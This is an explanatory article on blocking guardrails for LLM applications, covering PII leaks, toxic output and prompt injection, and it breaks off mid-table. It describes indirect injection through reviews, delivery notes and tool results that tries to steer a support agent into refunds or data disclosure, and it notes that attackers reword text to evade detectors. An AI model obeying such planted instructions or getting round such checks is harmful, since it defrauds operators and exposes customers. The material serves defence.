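# Guardrails That Block Personal Data Leaks, Toxic Output and Prompt Injection

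## What is a blocking guardrail, and where does it act?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies build applications around these models, such as chat assistants, coding tools and systems that answer customers' emails. In most of these, the model is only one component. Ordinary software collects the user's message, adds instructions and documents, sends it all to the model and processes the output. If the model can also call other programs, such as an order database or a payment system, and choose its next step based on the results, developers call the system an agent.

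Some failures in these applications cause harm immediately. A reply may leak personal information (PII), such as another customer's home address. It may be abusive or hateful, which is usually called toxic output. The model may also follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend, because someone wrote them into text the model reads. This is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, a web page or the output of a tool.

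A guardrail is an automatic check in an application's live path that can stop, alter or reroute an input or output before it takes effect. A blocking guardrail is one that can stop an input or output. In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, a review of 32 studies, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe guardrails as mechanisms within an agent's architecture that act while the agent is running. They argue for placing several at different stages, since one check may catch a failure that another misses.

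### The path of one request

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

An input guardrail, the first place a check can act, examines the customer's message. It can use that message and perhaps the earlier conversation, but not the model's response, which doesn't exist yet. That is enough to detect a card number the customer has pasted in, or a crude attempt to make the assistant ignore its instructions. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists content safety, topic control and masking personal data among the usual uses of input guardrails. Checks on the input and on the final output are the most common kinds.

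Next the application searches the shop's help pages and finds the returns policy, along with a few old customer reviews of the kettle. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, a retrieval check can validate, filter or rewrite these passages before the application inserts them into the prompt, the full text that the model receives. If someone has planted an instruction in a review, it enters at this step, so a check that covers only the customer's message will miss it.

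Then the model runs. To deal with the kettle, it needs information and a way to act, so it produces a tool call, which names a program and gives the arguments to run it with. The first call looks up order 4417, and a later one might refund it. A check can intercept each call before the program runs. Because calls are short and structured, some rules are easy to write, such as a rule that a refund must not exceed the price paid. But a check usually needs more information than the call contains. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents formally specified checks for agents that change orders and issue refunds, distinguishes whether an action is permitted from whether it is well-formed. Whether an action is permitted may depend on the shop's database, earlier actions, what the customer has already seen, or whether the agent has tried the same refund before. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark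 of agent failures that comes with guardrails for tool calls, each check receives the agent's current plan and context along with the proposed call and its arguments.

The database returns a record containing a name, an address, a price and a free-text delivery note. This tool output goes back to the model as further input, and a guardrail can check it too. The record may contain personal data that the customer never supplied, and the note may contain a planted instruction, since the shop doesn't necessarily know who wrote it. *Prompt Shields in Microsoft Foundry* describes the injection detector in Microsoft's platform for AI applications. The detector scans the user's input for attacks by the user, and scans both the user's input and the tool's response for attacks hidden in documents.

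The model may repeat this loop of calls and results several times before it writes its reply. An output guardrail then checks the complete reply before the customer receives it. This check is the last chance to catch an insult or a stranger's address, but it comes too late to undo the refund.

### Guardrails, evaluators and detectors

Teams that run a language model in production usually also evaluate the quality of its replies, often with similar software. Hamel Husain, in *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, distinguishes guardrails from this evaluation by when they run and what they are for. Guardrails run between the request and the response, typically with only a few milliseconds available. They use simple, explainable methods (text patterns, lists of forbidden words, format checks and small classifiers) to catch clear-cut, high-impact failures such as leaks of personal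 data, profanity or malformed code.

Evaluators typically run after the application has produced its response, one at a time or in batches, and do not block it. They measure qualities that simple rules cannot, such as whether an answer is factually correct or complete. Since nobody is waiting for the result, an evaluator can use heavier computation, such as a second language model that judges the response. The results go into dashboards, tests and later improvements to the product. The shop might learn from an evaluator that a tenth of last week's refund answers left out the deadline for returns, but too late to help the customers who received them.

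A guardrail's mistake, by contrast, affects a user immediately. Husain reports that teams treat false alarms as production bugs, so they version the rules, log every trigger and monitor the rates.

Guardrails are better distinguished from evaluators by when they run and whether they can stop a text than by how simple their method is. Husain's description fits a rule for card numbers well, but prompt injection is written in ordinary language, which a text pattern will not catch in general, so some guardrails have to use a language model. Husain allows for this when there is enough time, or in a cascade where a slow judge handles only the borderline cases. The same toxicity classifier can be part of an evaluator when it runs overnight on stored conversations, and part of a guardrail when it checks each reply before the customer sees it and can withhold it.

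That classifier is the detector, the rule or model that checks whether a text contains the failure. Many detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the guardrail acts. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a detector separately. The service described in its *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* returns a number between 0 and 1 for each safety check and takes no action. The developer has to write the code that responds to a score of 0.7, for example, with a warning, a redaction or a refusal, and the application has no guardrail until that code is in place.

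### What happens when a guardrail fires

Blocking is the bluntest response. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents, gives the example of a customer-support agent whose user asks for help with the equation 2x + 3 = 11. An input guardrail uses a second model to check whether the message is maths homework. If it is, the program raises an error, and the main model never starts, provided the developer has set the check to finish first. The developer decides what the user gets instead. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a service that returns a prewritten message when it blocks an input or a response.

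Redaction removes or masks the offending part of a text and lets the rest through. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the usual form, which replaces personal data with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. The shop's assistant could still tell a customer when a parcel arrived, without revealing which neighbour signed for it. But redaction also changes text that something else may depend on. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for an add-on to a Python library for building agents, warns that a pattern for email addresses also matches git@github.com in a command for copying code, and redacting it stops the command from running.

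Another option is to regenerate the output by sending it back for the model to try again. Pydantic gives the example of a guardrail that checks each answer for a source citation and, if there is none, returns the answer with an instruction to include one. Retries need more care around tools, because if a check rejects the result of a tool call and asks for a repeat, the tool runs twice. This hardly matters when looking up an order, but it could mean paying a refund twice.

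Rerouting hands the request to a different model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement from June of that year, describes a large deployment of this kind. Separate classifiers check requests to Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests; on average they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic argues that an answer from a weaker model is a far better experience than a refusal, but this holds only if the weaker model can safely take the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests now go to Claude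 Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and developers who use the model through its API must set up the switch themselves.

Finally, the application can ask a human for approval. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a support agent tries to cancel an order, but the developer has marked the cancellation tool as needing approval. The run pauses before the tool executes, and the application stores its state. The same run continues once a person approves or rejects the cancellation, which may be much later. A developer can also combine these responses. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* first return corrective feedback to the agent. If the agent uses up its retries, they block the call permanently and send a person an alert with the full history of the exchange.

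### Counting a detector's errors

Each of these actions depends on the detector deciding correctly, but a detector can miss a real failure or flag harmless text. The invented figures below are for 10,000 messages to the shop's assistant, 100 of which contain a prompt injection.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
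| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real failures, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. A detector that flags only 2% of harmless messages can still be wrong about more than two thirds of the messages it flags, because harmless messages are so much more common than real failures.

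Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the shop raises it, the detector might flag 75 of the injections and 99 of the harmless messages. The false-positive rate would fall to 1% and precision would rise to about 43%, but 25 attacks would get through instead of 10.

Published figures often use a different measure. Anthropic's "less than 5% of sessions" is a trigger rate, which counts justified and mistaken interventions together. The equivalent in the table is 288 of 10,000 messages, or 2.9%. Readers can't calculate the false-positive rate or the precision from a trigger rate without knowing how many of the flagged requests were harmless.

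### Guardrails and safety training

Developers also try to prevent bad outputs by changing the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts such training in a first layer of defence and guardrails in a second, which developers add when they build the model into a product. In its report on protective measures, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly separates training a model to refuse from detecting and intervening on its inputs and outputs.

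A guardrail is part of the system around the model, so its operator can tighten it, replace it or switch it off without retraining the model. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for the small group of organisations that received Mythos. Someone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and runs it elsewhere gets the refusals it learned in training, but not the original operator's guardrails.

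Training and guardrails are both needed, because training reduces the number of bad outputs a guardrail has to catch but does not eliminate them. Bengio and colleagues report that in developers' own tests of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers with ten tries succeeded at prompt injection about half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes growing use of systems that combine safety-trained models with input and output filters.

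### What the check never receives

A guardrail covers only the text that passes through it, and gaps are easy to overlook when an application checks both input and output. In Pydantic's add-on, the input guardrail screens the user's prompt on the first request to the model. Tool arguments and tool results go unchecked unless the developer adds a separate guardrail for them. The filters described in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* check user inputs and model responses, but not the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

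A guardrail's settings can also leave gaps. Microsoft's guardrail overview for its Foundry platform describes a developer who gives an agent its own guardrail, with violence detection on only the user's input and the final output. This guardrail completely overrides the underlying model's, so nothing scans what the agent sends to its tools or receives from them.

When a guardrail checks more than the user's own messages, the user can run into a block because of text somebody else wrote. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5, for example, cover everything the model reads, including files, web results and content from connected services.

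Applications made of several agents are even harder to cover with guardrails. In OpenAI's kit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails apply to functions the developer has defined, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* lists several built-in tools that bypass them, including the one that runs commands on the computer. When one agent directs others, OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. For the shop, that means checking the refund call itself, whichever agent makes it.

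## Which failures justify blocking a response?

The shop's developers could write a check for any failure they can describe, including a wrong fact or a brusque tone. But any blocking check will sometimes stop a harmless reply, so they have to decide which failures justify blocking a response. On hamel.dev, Husain recommends guardrails for "objective failures requiring intervention" and evaluators for subjective or nuanced criteria. This does not settle which failures require intervention, and some severe failures are not objective.

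### Four tests

One test is how much harm a single failure does, rather than the total over a year, because a guardrail acts on one text at a time. If the assistant's replies are all slightly too long, the shop may lose more goodwill than it would from one leaked address, but no single long reply is worth withholding. The developers would do better to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

It also matters whether the failure can be undone. The shop can correct a wrong delivery date in its next message, but it can't take back an address that a stranger has already seen. A refund paid to a fraudster is somewhere in between, since the bank may recover some of the money. An evaluator that finds a reversible failure overnight still does some good.

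The failure must also be one that a guardrail can detect in the little time it usually has, using only the text and any context the developer provides. It can find a sixteen-digit card number from the text alone, but it needs other information to tell whether a promised discount exists.

Finally, whether to block depends on how much harm a wrongful block would do. A shop's customer who is wrongly refused may rephrase the question, phone the shop or buy elsewhere. On a crisis line, a refusal could leave someone without help. The harm also depends on what the guardrail does, because masking one number does less damage than withholding the whole reply.

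### The expected-cost rule

A short calculation combines the four tests. Let p be the probability that a text contains the failure. C_miss is the harm from letting a real failure through, which depends on how bad one instance is and how much of the damage is reversible. C_false is the harm from blocking a harmless text. Correct decisions count as zero harm.

Letting the text through then costs p × C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_false. Blocking is cheaper when

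(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule: block when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a leaked bank account number costs the shop €10,000 and a wrongful block costs €5. The threshold is 5 / 10,005, or about 0.05%. The shop should block a reply with even a one in 2,000 chance of containing a leak, and so accept up to 2,000 wrongful blocks to prevent one leak. If a miss and a wrongful block cost the same, the threshold is 50%, and the shop should block only when a failure is more likely than not.

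The same detector result can therefore justify opposite decisions. Suppose a reply has a 10% chance of containing the failure. Blocking it costs an average of €4.50 whichever failure it is. Letting it through costs an average of €1,000 for the account number, but only 50 cents for a failure that costs €5, such as a curt answer.

A detector affects the rule by changing p. Before any check runs, p is the share of all texts that contain the failure. A good detector moves it close to 1 for some texts and close to 0 for the rest, while a useless one leaves it unchanged. When the threshold is low, the detector has to be very good at telling which texts are harmless. In the invented table for the shop's prompt-injection detector, 10 of the 9,712 messages it let through were attacks, or about 0.1%. If each attack cost €10,000, that would be twice the 0.05% threshold, so the rule would have the shop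 block those messages too, and therefore all of its traffic. Letting them through would cost €100,000, while blocking the 9,702 harmless ones would cost €48,510.

A shop that gets this answer needs a better detector or a less powerful assistant. If it capped refunds so that a successful attack cost only €1,000, the threshold would rise to about 0.5%. It could then let the unflagged messages through and still block the flagged ones, 31% of which are attacks.

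The rule depends on numbers that are hard to get. The developer has to compare the detector's scores with labelled examples from the application's own traffic, because a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of a failure. The developer also has to estimate the harm from each type of error, and the two types often affect different people. When the assistant leaks an address, the person who lives there bears most of the harm. A shop that counts only its own losses will set C_miss too low and block too little.

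### Applying the tests

The table gives a rough judgement for the shop's assistant. A bank or a clinic would fill in some of the cells differently.

| Failure | Harm from one instance | Can anyone undo it? | Can a machine recognise it in the moment? | Cost of a wrongful block | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked account number | High | No | Usually | Low, if only the number is masked | Redact or block |
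| Toxic reply | Slight to severe | Partly | Clear cases only | Moderate, sometimes high | Block clear cases, flag the rest |
| Prompt injection | Depends on what the model can do | Depends on the action | Partly | Moderate | Block risky actions, flag doubtful text |
| Factual error | Slight to severe | Often, if someone notices | Rarely | High | Evaluate afterwards |
| Poor tone | Slight | Yes | Unreliably | Moderate | Evaluate afterwards |
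| Malformed output | Slight to moderate | Yes, before anything uses it | Yes | Very low | Regenerate |
| Off-topic reply | Usually slight | Yes | Often | Moderate | Redirect, or evaluate afterwards |

A leaked account number is the failure that best justifies blocking, because its format is easy to recognise and it can be redacted without withholding the rest of the reply. The remaining difficulty is deciding whose number it is. A customer who asks which account a refund went to should get an answer, so the check has to compare the number with that customer's own record. Personal information without a fixed format, such as a name in a delivery note, is harder to recognise.

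A failure, such as malformed output, can justify blocking without being severe. Suppose the assistant has to return an order number and an amount in a fixed format, and it leaves out a bracket. A parser, the program that reads the format, detects this with certainty, so p is 1. The rule's threshold is below 1 whenever a miss does any harm, so the guardrail should block the output even if the harm is small. The application then reruns the model, and the customer may only notice a short delay.

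A factual error can be much more harmful. A wrong answer about whether a kettle is safe to use after its base has got wet could injure someone. But a guardrail would need the right answer to detect the error, and an application that had that answer could often have used it in the reply. Some facts, such as prices and returns deadlines, are exceptions because a program can compare them with the shop's database and block a reply that doesn't match. For open questions, a check that blocked every doubtful answer would also block many correct ones.

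Poor tone does little harm in one message, and people disagree about what counts as poor tone. Off-topic replies are easier to detect, but the harm depends on the topic. If the shop's assistant helps with a maths problem, the shop pays for a little computation, but a recommended dose of medicine may hurt someone. Blocking medical advice can therefore make sense even in an application that otherwise allows off-topic replies.

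### When to flag without blocking

Toxic output and prompt injection are standard targets for guardrails, yet both fit the tests less neatly than a leaked account number.

Toxic output ranges from a mild insult to a threat, so it has no single C_miss. Detecting it also depends on context. A customer might report that a courier abused her and paste in what he wrote. An accurate summary by the assistant may repeat his slurs, and a guardrail that blocks the summary suppresses her complaint. Content policies also differ, so a reply that breaks the rules of a children's learning app may be acceptable in a tool for novelists.

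A prompt injection detector often finds an attempt before any harm has occurred. Whether the attempt causes harm depends on whether the model follows the injected instructions and what it can do. An attacker who takes over an assistant that can only read public help pages may get nothing more than a useless answer to his own question, but the same attack on an assistant that can issue refunds may cost money. Harmless text can also look like an attack. For example, a customer may forward a suspicious email and ask whether the shop really sent it, and the assistant has to read the email to answer.

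In such cases the guardrail can flag the text, which means letting it through and recording it for a person or a slower program to review. To see when flagging is better, let r be the cost of reviewing one flagged text and g the share of the harm that a review can repair afterwards, for example through an apology or a correction. The average cost of flagging a text is then r + p × (1 − g) × C_miss.

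Suppose an unpleasant reply costs €100, a wrongful block €20 and a review €1, and a review can repair 80% of the harm. With only two options, blocking or letting through, the shop should block above 20 / 120, or about 17%. If it can also flag, the cheapest choices are:

- below 1.25%, let the reply through;
- between 1.25% and 47.5%, let it through and flag it;
- above 47.5%, block it.

At a probability of 30%, letting the reply through costs €30 on average, blocking it €14 and flagging it €7. Flagging has this advantage only because a review can repair some of the harm (g). If a review can repair nothing, flagging only adds the cost of the review. So flagging is a reasonable response to a rude remark, but a poor one to a reply that encourages a distressed user to harm himself, because a reviewer who reads the flag the next morning may be too late.

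The same distinction applies to prompt injection. The shop can let the model read a suspicious message but require a person to approve any refund for the rest of the conversation. The customer with the suspicious email still gets an answer, and an attacker can't get a refund automatically. If the agent can send an email or transfer money within seconds, the guardrail should block the action, even if it let the text through, because flagging alone would lead to a review only after the action.

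Attackers also make the calculation less reliable, because they adapt to the check. They can reword a message until the detector gives it a low score, so an estimate of p from last month's traffic may be too low for this month's attacks. A flag-only system lets them keep trying, although it also records their attempts for the operator. If a system is exposed to determined attackers, this is a reason to block at a lower probability than past data alone would suggest.

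### What OWASP's ranking can and cannot support

Developers often choose what to guard against from published lists of risks. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Hundreds of security experts contributed to the August 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) says is based on thousands of real incidents. It ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second.

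Practitioners' votes still make up about 75% of the ranking, and incident data makes up about 25%. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security company Invicti, the project collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Cyber Security News reports that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and collections of cases where AI caused harm.

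The vote and the incident data differ most on prompt injection. Voters ranked it first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect" in which teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the incident count understates the risk.

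Strong defences could explain the low count of injection incidents, as OWASP suggests. But this explanation is hard to refute, because a high count would show that injection is dangerous, and OWASP takes a low count to show that teams are defending against the danger. Leaks of sensitive information offer a partial test. Companies also work hard to prevent these, yet they rank second in both votes and incidents. If defences keep recorded injection incidents low, they should have lowered the incident ranking of leaks too, unless they work much better against injection.

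That is doubtful, because attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time in the developers' tests that Bengio and colleagues reported. If defences do have a strong effect, it would have to come mostly from the software around the model, such as limits on what the model can do. OWASP advises teams to concentrate on that software, and such an effect is possible, but the incident counts don't show it.

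Differences in how incidents are recorded could produce the same gap even without any defence. A leak has a visible result and often a victim who complains, but if an injection caused it, the company may never find out. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out a customer file, whoever records the incident may reasonably classify it as disclosure, or as excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The vulnerability databases may also bias the count, since they mainly record flaws in widely used software and may never include an attack on one shop's own assistant.

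To separate these explanations, OWASP would need to label each incident by cause and result, and compare how often attacks succeed in well-defended and poorly defended applications. Until then, injection's first-place ranking is good evidence of what practitioners worry about but weak evidence of how often injection causes damage. Neither kind of evidence gives a developer the value of p for a particular message, or the harm an attack would do to a particular application.

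Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Invicti reports that it ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. It finished seventh overall, up from ninth in the previous edition. Despite its high incident ranking, few guardrails block it, because false statements are hard to recognise in real time. OWASP's recommendations include basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them.

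Verification matters most when a wrong answer leads to an action. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. A guardrail could hold back urgent tickets until a test reproduces the problem, since no guardrail could recognise every invented flaw from the wording. It is much easier for the developer to check a structured action like this than to judge whether a paragraph is true.

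Toxic output has no entry of its own in the ten categories that SC Media lists. The list is about security, and an abusive reply can harm its reader without a security breach. Infosecurity Magazine mentions harmful content as a possible result of prompt injection. The missing entry therefore doesn't show that toxic output is rare or harmless, and a developer has to judge it by the four tests.

### Where the law sets the costs

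For some failures, the law imposes consequences that the operator can't choose. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, imposes duties after a personal data leak, though it doesn't mention guardrails. The legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that, under Article 4(12), a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An assistant that sends one customer another customer's address could well cause such a breach.

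Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to report a personal data breach to its supervisory authority (GDPR.eu, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*). It must do so promptly, and if possible within 72 hours of learning of the breach. If it takes longer, it must give reasons. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The company that hosts the model may be a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf and must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

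When the risk to the people affected is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them as well. So a first name alone might require no notification, while a name with an address and a bank account number might require the shop to notify both the authority and the customer. These duties raise C_miss. They also give the shop a reason to catch a leak before the reply goes out, because an evaluator that finds it the next morning can't undo the disclosure, and finding it may start the 72-hour deadline.

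The EU may relax these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection and the reporting of cyber incidents. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported in November that the proposal would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches companies have to report. No obligation has changed yet, and the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

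A newer law goes further and bans AI systems for what they generate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Apps that do this are commonly called nudification apps. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

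For a company that supplies such a system, the ban applies in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to produce the material, and adding a filter doesn't make it lawful. The second is when the system has a different purpose but the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the supplier lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse. A general image generator could fall into this second group. The regulation's introductory text lists safeguards that could help, including prompt guardrails, content classifiers and filters, and training the model to refuse.

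Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. One forbidden image therefore doesn't automatically put the supplier in breach, but a supplier that learns of a workaround has to take reasonable steps to fix it. The ban on use is narrower and applies to someone who uses a system for the purpose of making such material, not to someone who generates it by accident.

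On the four tests, the case for blocking is very strong. One image can do lasting harm, nobody can reliably recall it once it spreads, and refusing a harmless picture usually does little harm. Recognition is harder than it first appears, because the first ban depends on consent and an image filter can't detect whether the person agreed. The ban also exempts cartoonish depictions and edits that merely brighten an existing image. A general-purpose generator can avoid most of these distinctions with a broader rule, such as refusing all realistic nude images of identifiable people. Some medical tools can't use that rule because they need lawful images it would block.

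Developers also need to test their safeguards, which can mean trying to make the system produce prohibited content. The regulation allows for such tests involving child sexual abuse material where national law recognises a defence for them. The details of both bans are still developing, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

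Guardrails help only where the operator wants to prevent the output, so stopping nudification services is a task for regulators. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, the day after the bans took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.

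## How is personal information found and removed before it leaks?

An application like the shop's assistant can leak personal information in three ways. A user may paste it into a prompt, the application may retrieve a record and show it to the wrong person, or the model may reproduce something it memorised in training. The best place to check for personal information depends on how it could leak.

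### Where the data escapes

Suppose an employee of the shop pastes a customer's complaint into the assistant to get a summary, and the complaint includes an address and a card number. The text goes to the company that runs the model, perhaps through other companies, so the data has left the shop even if the summary contains none of it. An input guardrail can prevent this only if it runs on the shop's own computers, before the prompt leaves them.

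Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what can happen to such data by planting secrets in two million prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported on 19 November that the company had found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. Each prompt contained its own web links and working credentials, such as keys to empty AWS accounts, so any use of a secret meant that someone had read that prompt. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the earliest breach dated back to mid-July, but none of the three hosting companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the stolen keys within hours.

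Some leaks happened without a break-in. Many services offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep prompts after answering them. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, writes that one AI lab extracted secret links from about two thirds of the prompts sent with this setting. A request may also pass through several intermediaries, each of which can see the whole prompt and response. One of them forwarded traffic to a marketplace it had not disclosed. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that stops secrets before they reach a model, but the findings come from Dragos.

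OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It says the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

The bait consisted of links and credentials, so the test doesn't measure how often thieves exploit names and addresses. But anyone who copies whole prompts also gets the personal data in them, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the bait. The shop also can't use the results to calculate how likely its own prompts are to be stolen. A shop that deals directly with one provider exposes its prompts to fewer companies than one that buys from the cheapest seller in a marketplace. Either way, the shop can't take back a prompt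 it has sent, so it makes sense to remove whatever the model doesn't need before sending it. A detector that runs on another company's servers also receives the unredacted text, so the same concern applies to it.

Retrieved records can leak personal information from the shop's own database to the wrong customer. Suppose the assistant swaps two digits and looks up order 4471 instead of 4417. The application can best catch this when it checks the tool output, because it still has the record's customer number and can compare it with that of the logged-in customer. An output guardrail can check again later, but by the time the model has written "your parcel went to 14 Mill Lane", the customer number may be gone.

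Language models can memorise some passages from their training text and reproduce them word for word, particularly passages that occur many times. If a model outputs a stranger's phone number this way, the number is in neither the user's message nor the retrieved records, so only an output guardrail can catch it in a live application. The guardrail can't distinguish a memorised number from an invented one, but masking an invented number usually does little harm. Developers can also remove personal data from the text before training, though a filter that finds 98% of identifiers would still leave 20 million in a collection of a billion.

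### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a pattern, usually a regular expression, that describes the form of a text. A pattern for an email address might require some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. One for a card number might require sixteen digits, with or without spaces. OpenAI's announcement of a newer kind of detector says that patterns work well in narrow cases but often miss subtler personal information and handle context poorly.

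They also match too much. A sixteen-digit parcel tracking number fits the card pattern perfectly. A checksum removes most of these false alarms, because card numbers follow an arithmetic rule called the Luhn test:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is above 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten.

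In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the test doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s. The 4 becomes 8, the seven 1s become 2s and add 14, and the other eight 1s add 8. The total is 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of ten, so one random number in ten passes. If customers send the shop 1,000 sixteen-digit tracking numbers a day, about 100 of them will still look like card numbers. A number can also pass without belonging to a real card. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes, but payment companies publish it for testing software.

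The checksum can also cause a detector to miss a real card number. If a customer mistypes one digit, the result always fails the test, and a detector that requires a pass will let it through. Yet anyone who suspects a typo can narrow the real number down to sixteen candidates, the only numbers that pass and differ from the mistyped one by a single digit. The shop should probably mask any sixteen digits next to the word "card", whether or not they pass.

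Phone numbers and dates of birth have no checksum, and names don't even have a pattern.

### Names and addresses

Developers commonly use named-entity recognition to find names. A model learns from text in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations, then labels such names in new text. It uses the surrounding words, so it can label Jordan as a person in "Hi Jordan" and as a country in "flights to Jordan". Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for detecting and masking personal data, combines such a model with patterns and checksums. It can also raise a match's confidence score when a word such as "phone" is nearby.

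Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, divide the work in a similar way. Rules find phone numbers, card numbers, tax identifiers and access tokens, while a small model, which also checks for unsafe content, finds names and addresses. They tested it on 1,810 invented Russian examples and reported F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. On addresses, one version of the model scored 0.5% by itself and 65.9% as part of the full pipeline. The model often marked the city, street and flat as separate items, but the benchmark expected one unbroken address, and the pipeline merged the pieces. Three separate masks might have hidden the address just as well. A score that requires exact boundaries therefore partly measures how the model divides the text, so developers who want to prevent leaks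 should also count how many characters of personal data remain visible.

Recognising a name doesn't show that it is private. If a customer asks the shop who wrote a cookbook, masking the author's name would make the answer useless.

### How Privacy Filter labels a text

A token classifier labels every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It can learn labels such as "name of a private person", not only "name". In April 2026, OpenAI released a token classifier, Privacy Filter, for anyone to download, along with a technical description called a model card (OpenAI, 2026). The filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. Text can therefore stay on the user's machine until the filter has masked the personal information in it.

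The filter detects eight categories:

- names of private people, including usernames
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web and IP addresses that are private or identify someone
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers, including card numbers
- secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

For each of the eight categories, a token can begin an item, continue it, end it, or be the whole item. With one more class for background text, that makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes.

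OpenAI built the filter from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that scores these 33 classes. A language model produces text one token at a time, using only what came before. The filter labels all the tokens in one forward pass, a single run through the network, and uses the text on both sides of each token. This helps when the words that identify a number come after it, as in "442 222 47571 is my home landline number".

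Choosing the best class for each token separately can produce an impossible result, such as a name that begins but never ends. Suppose the filter reaches "Maya Chen" in a letter and gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| | Begins a name | Ends a name | Is a whole name | Background |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maya | 50% | 0% | 35% | 15% |
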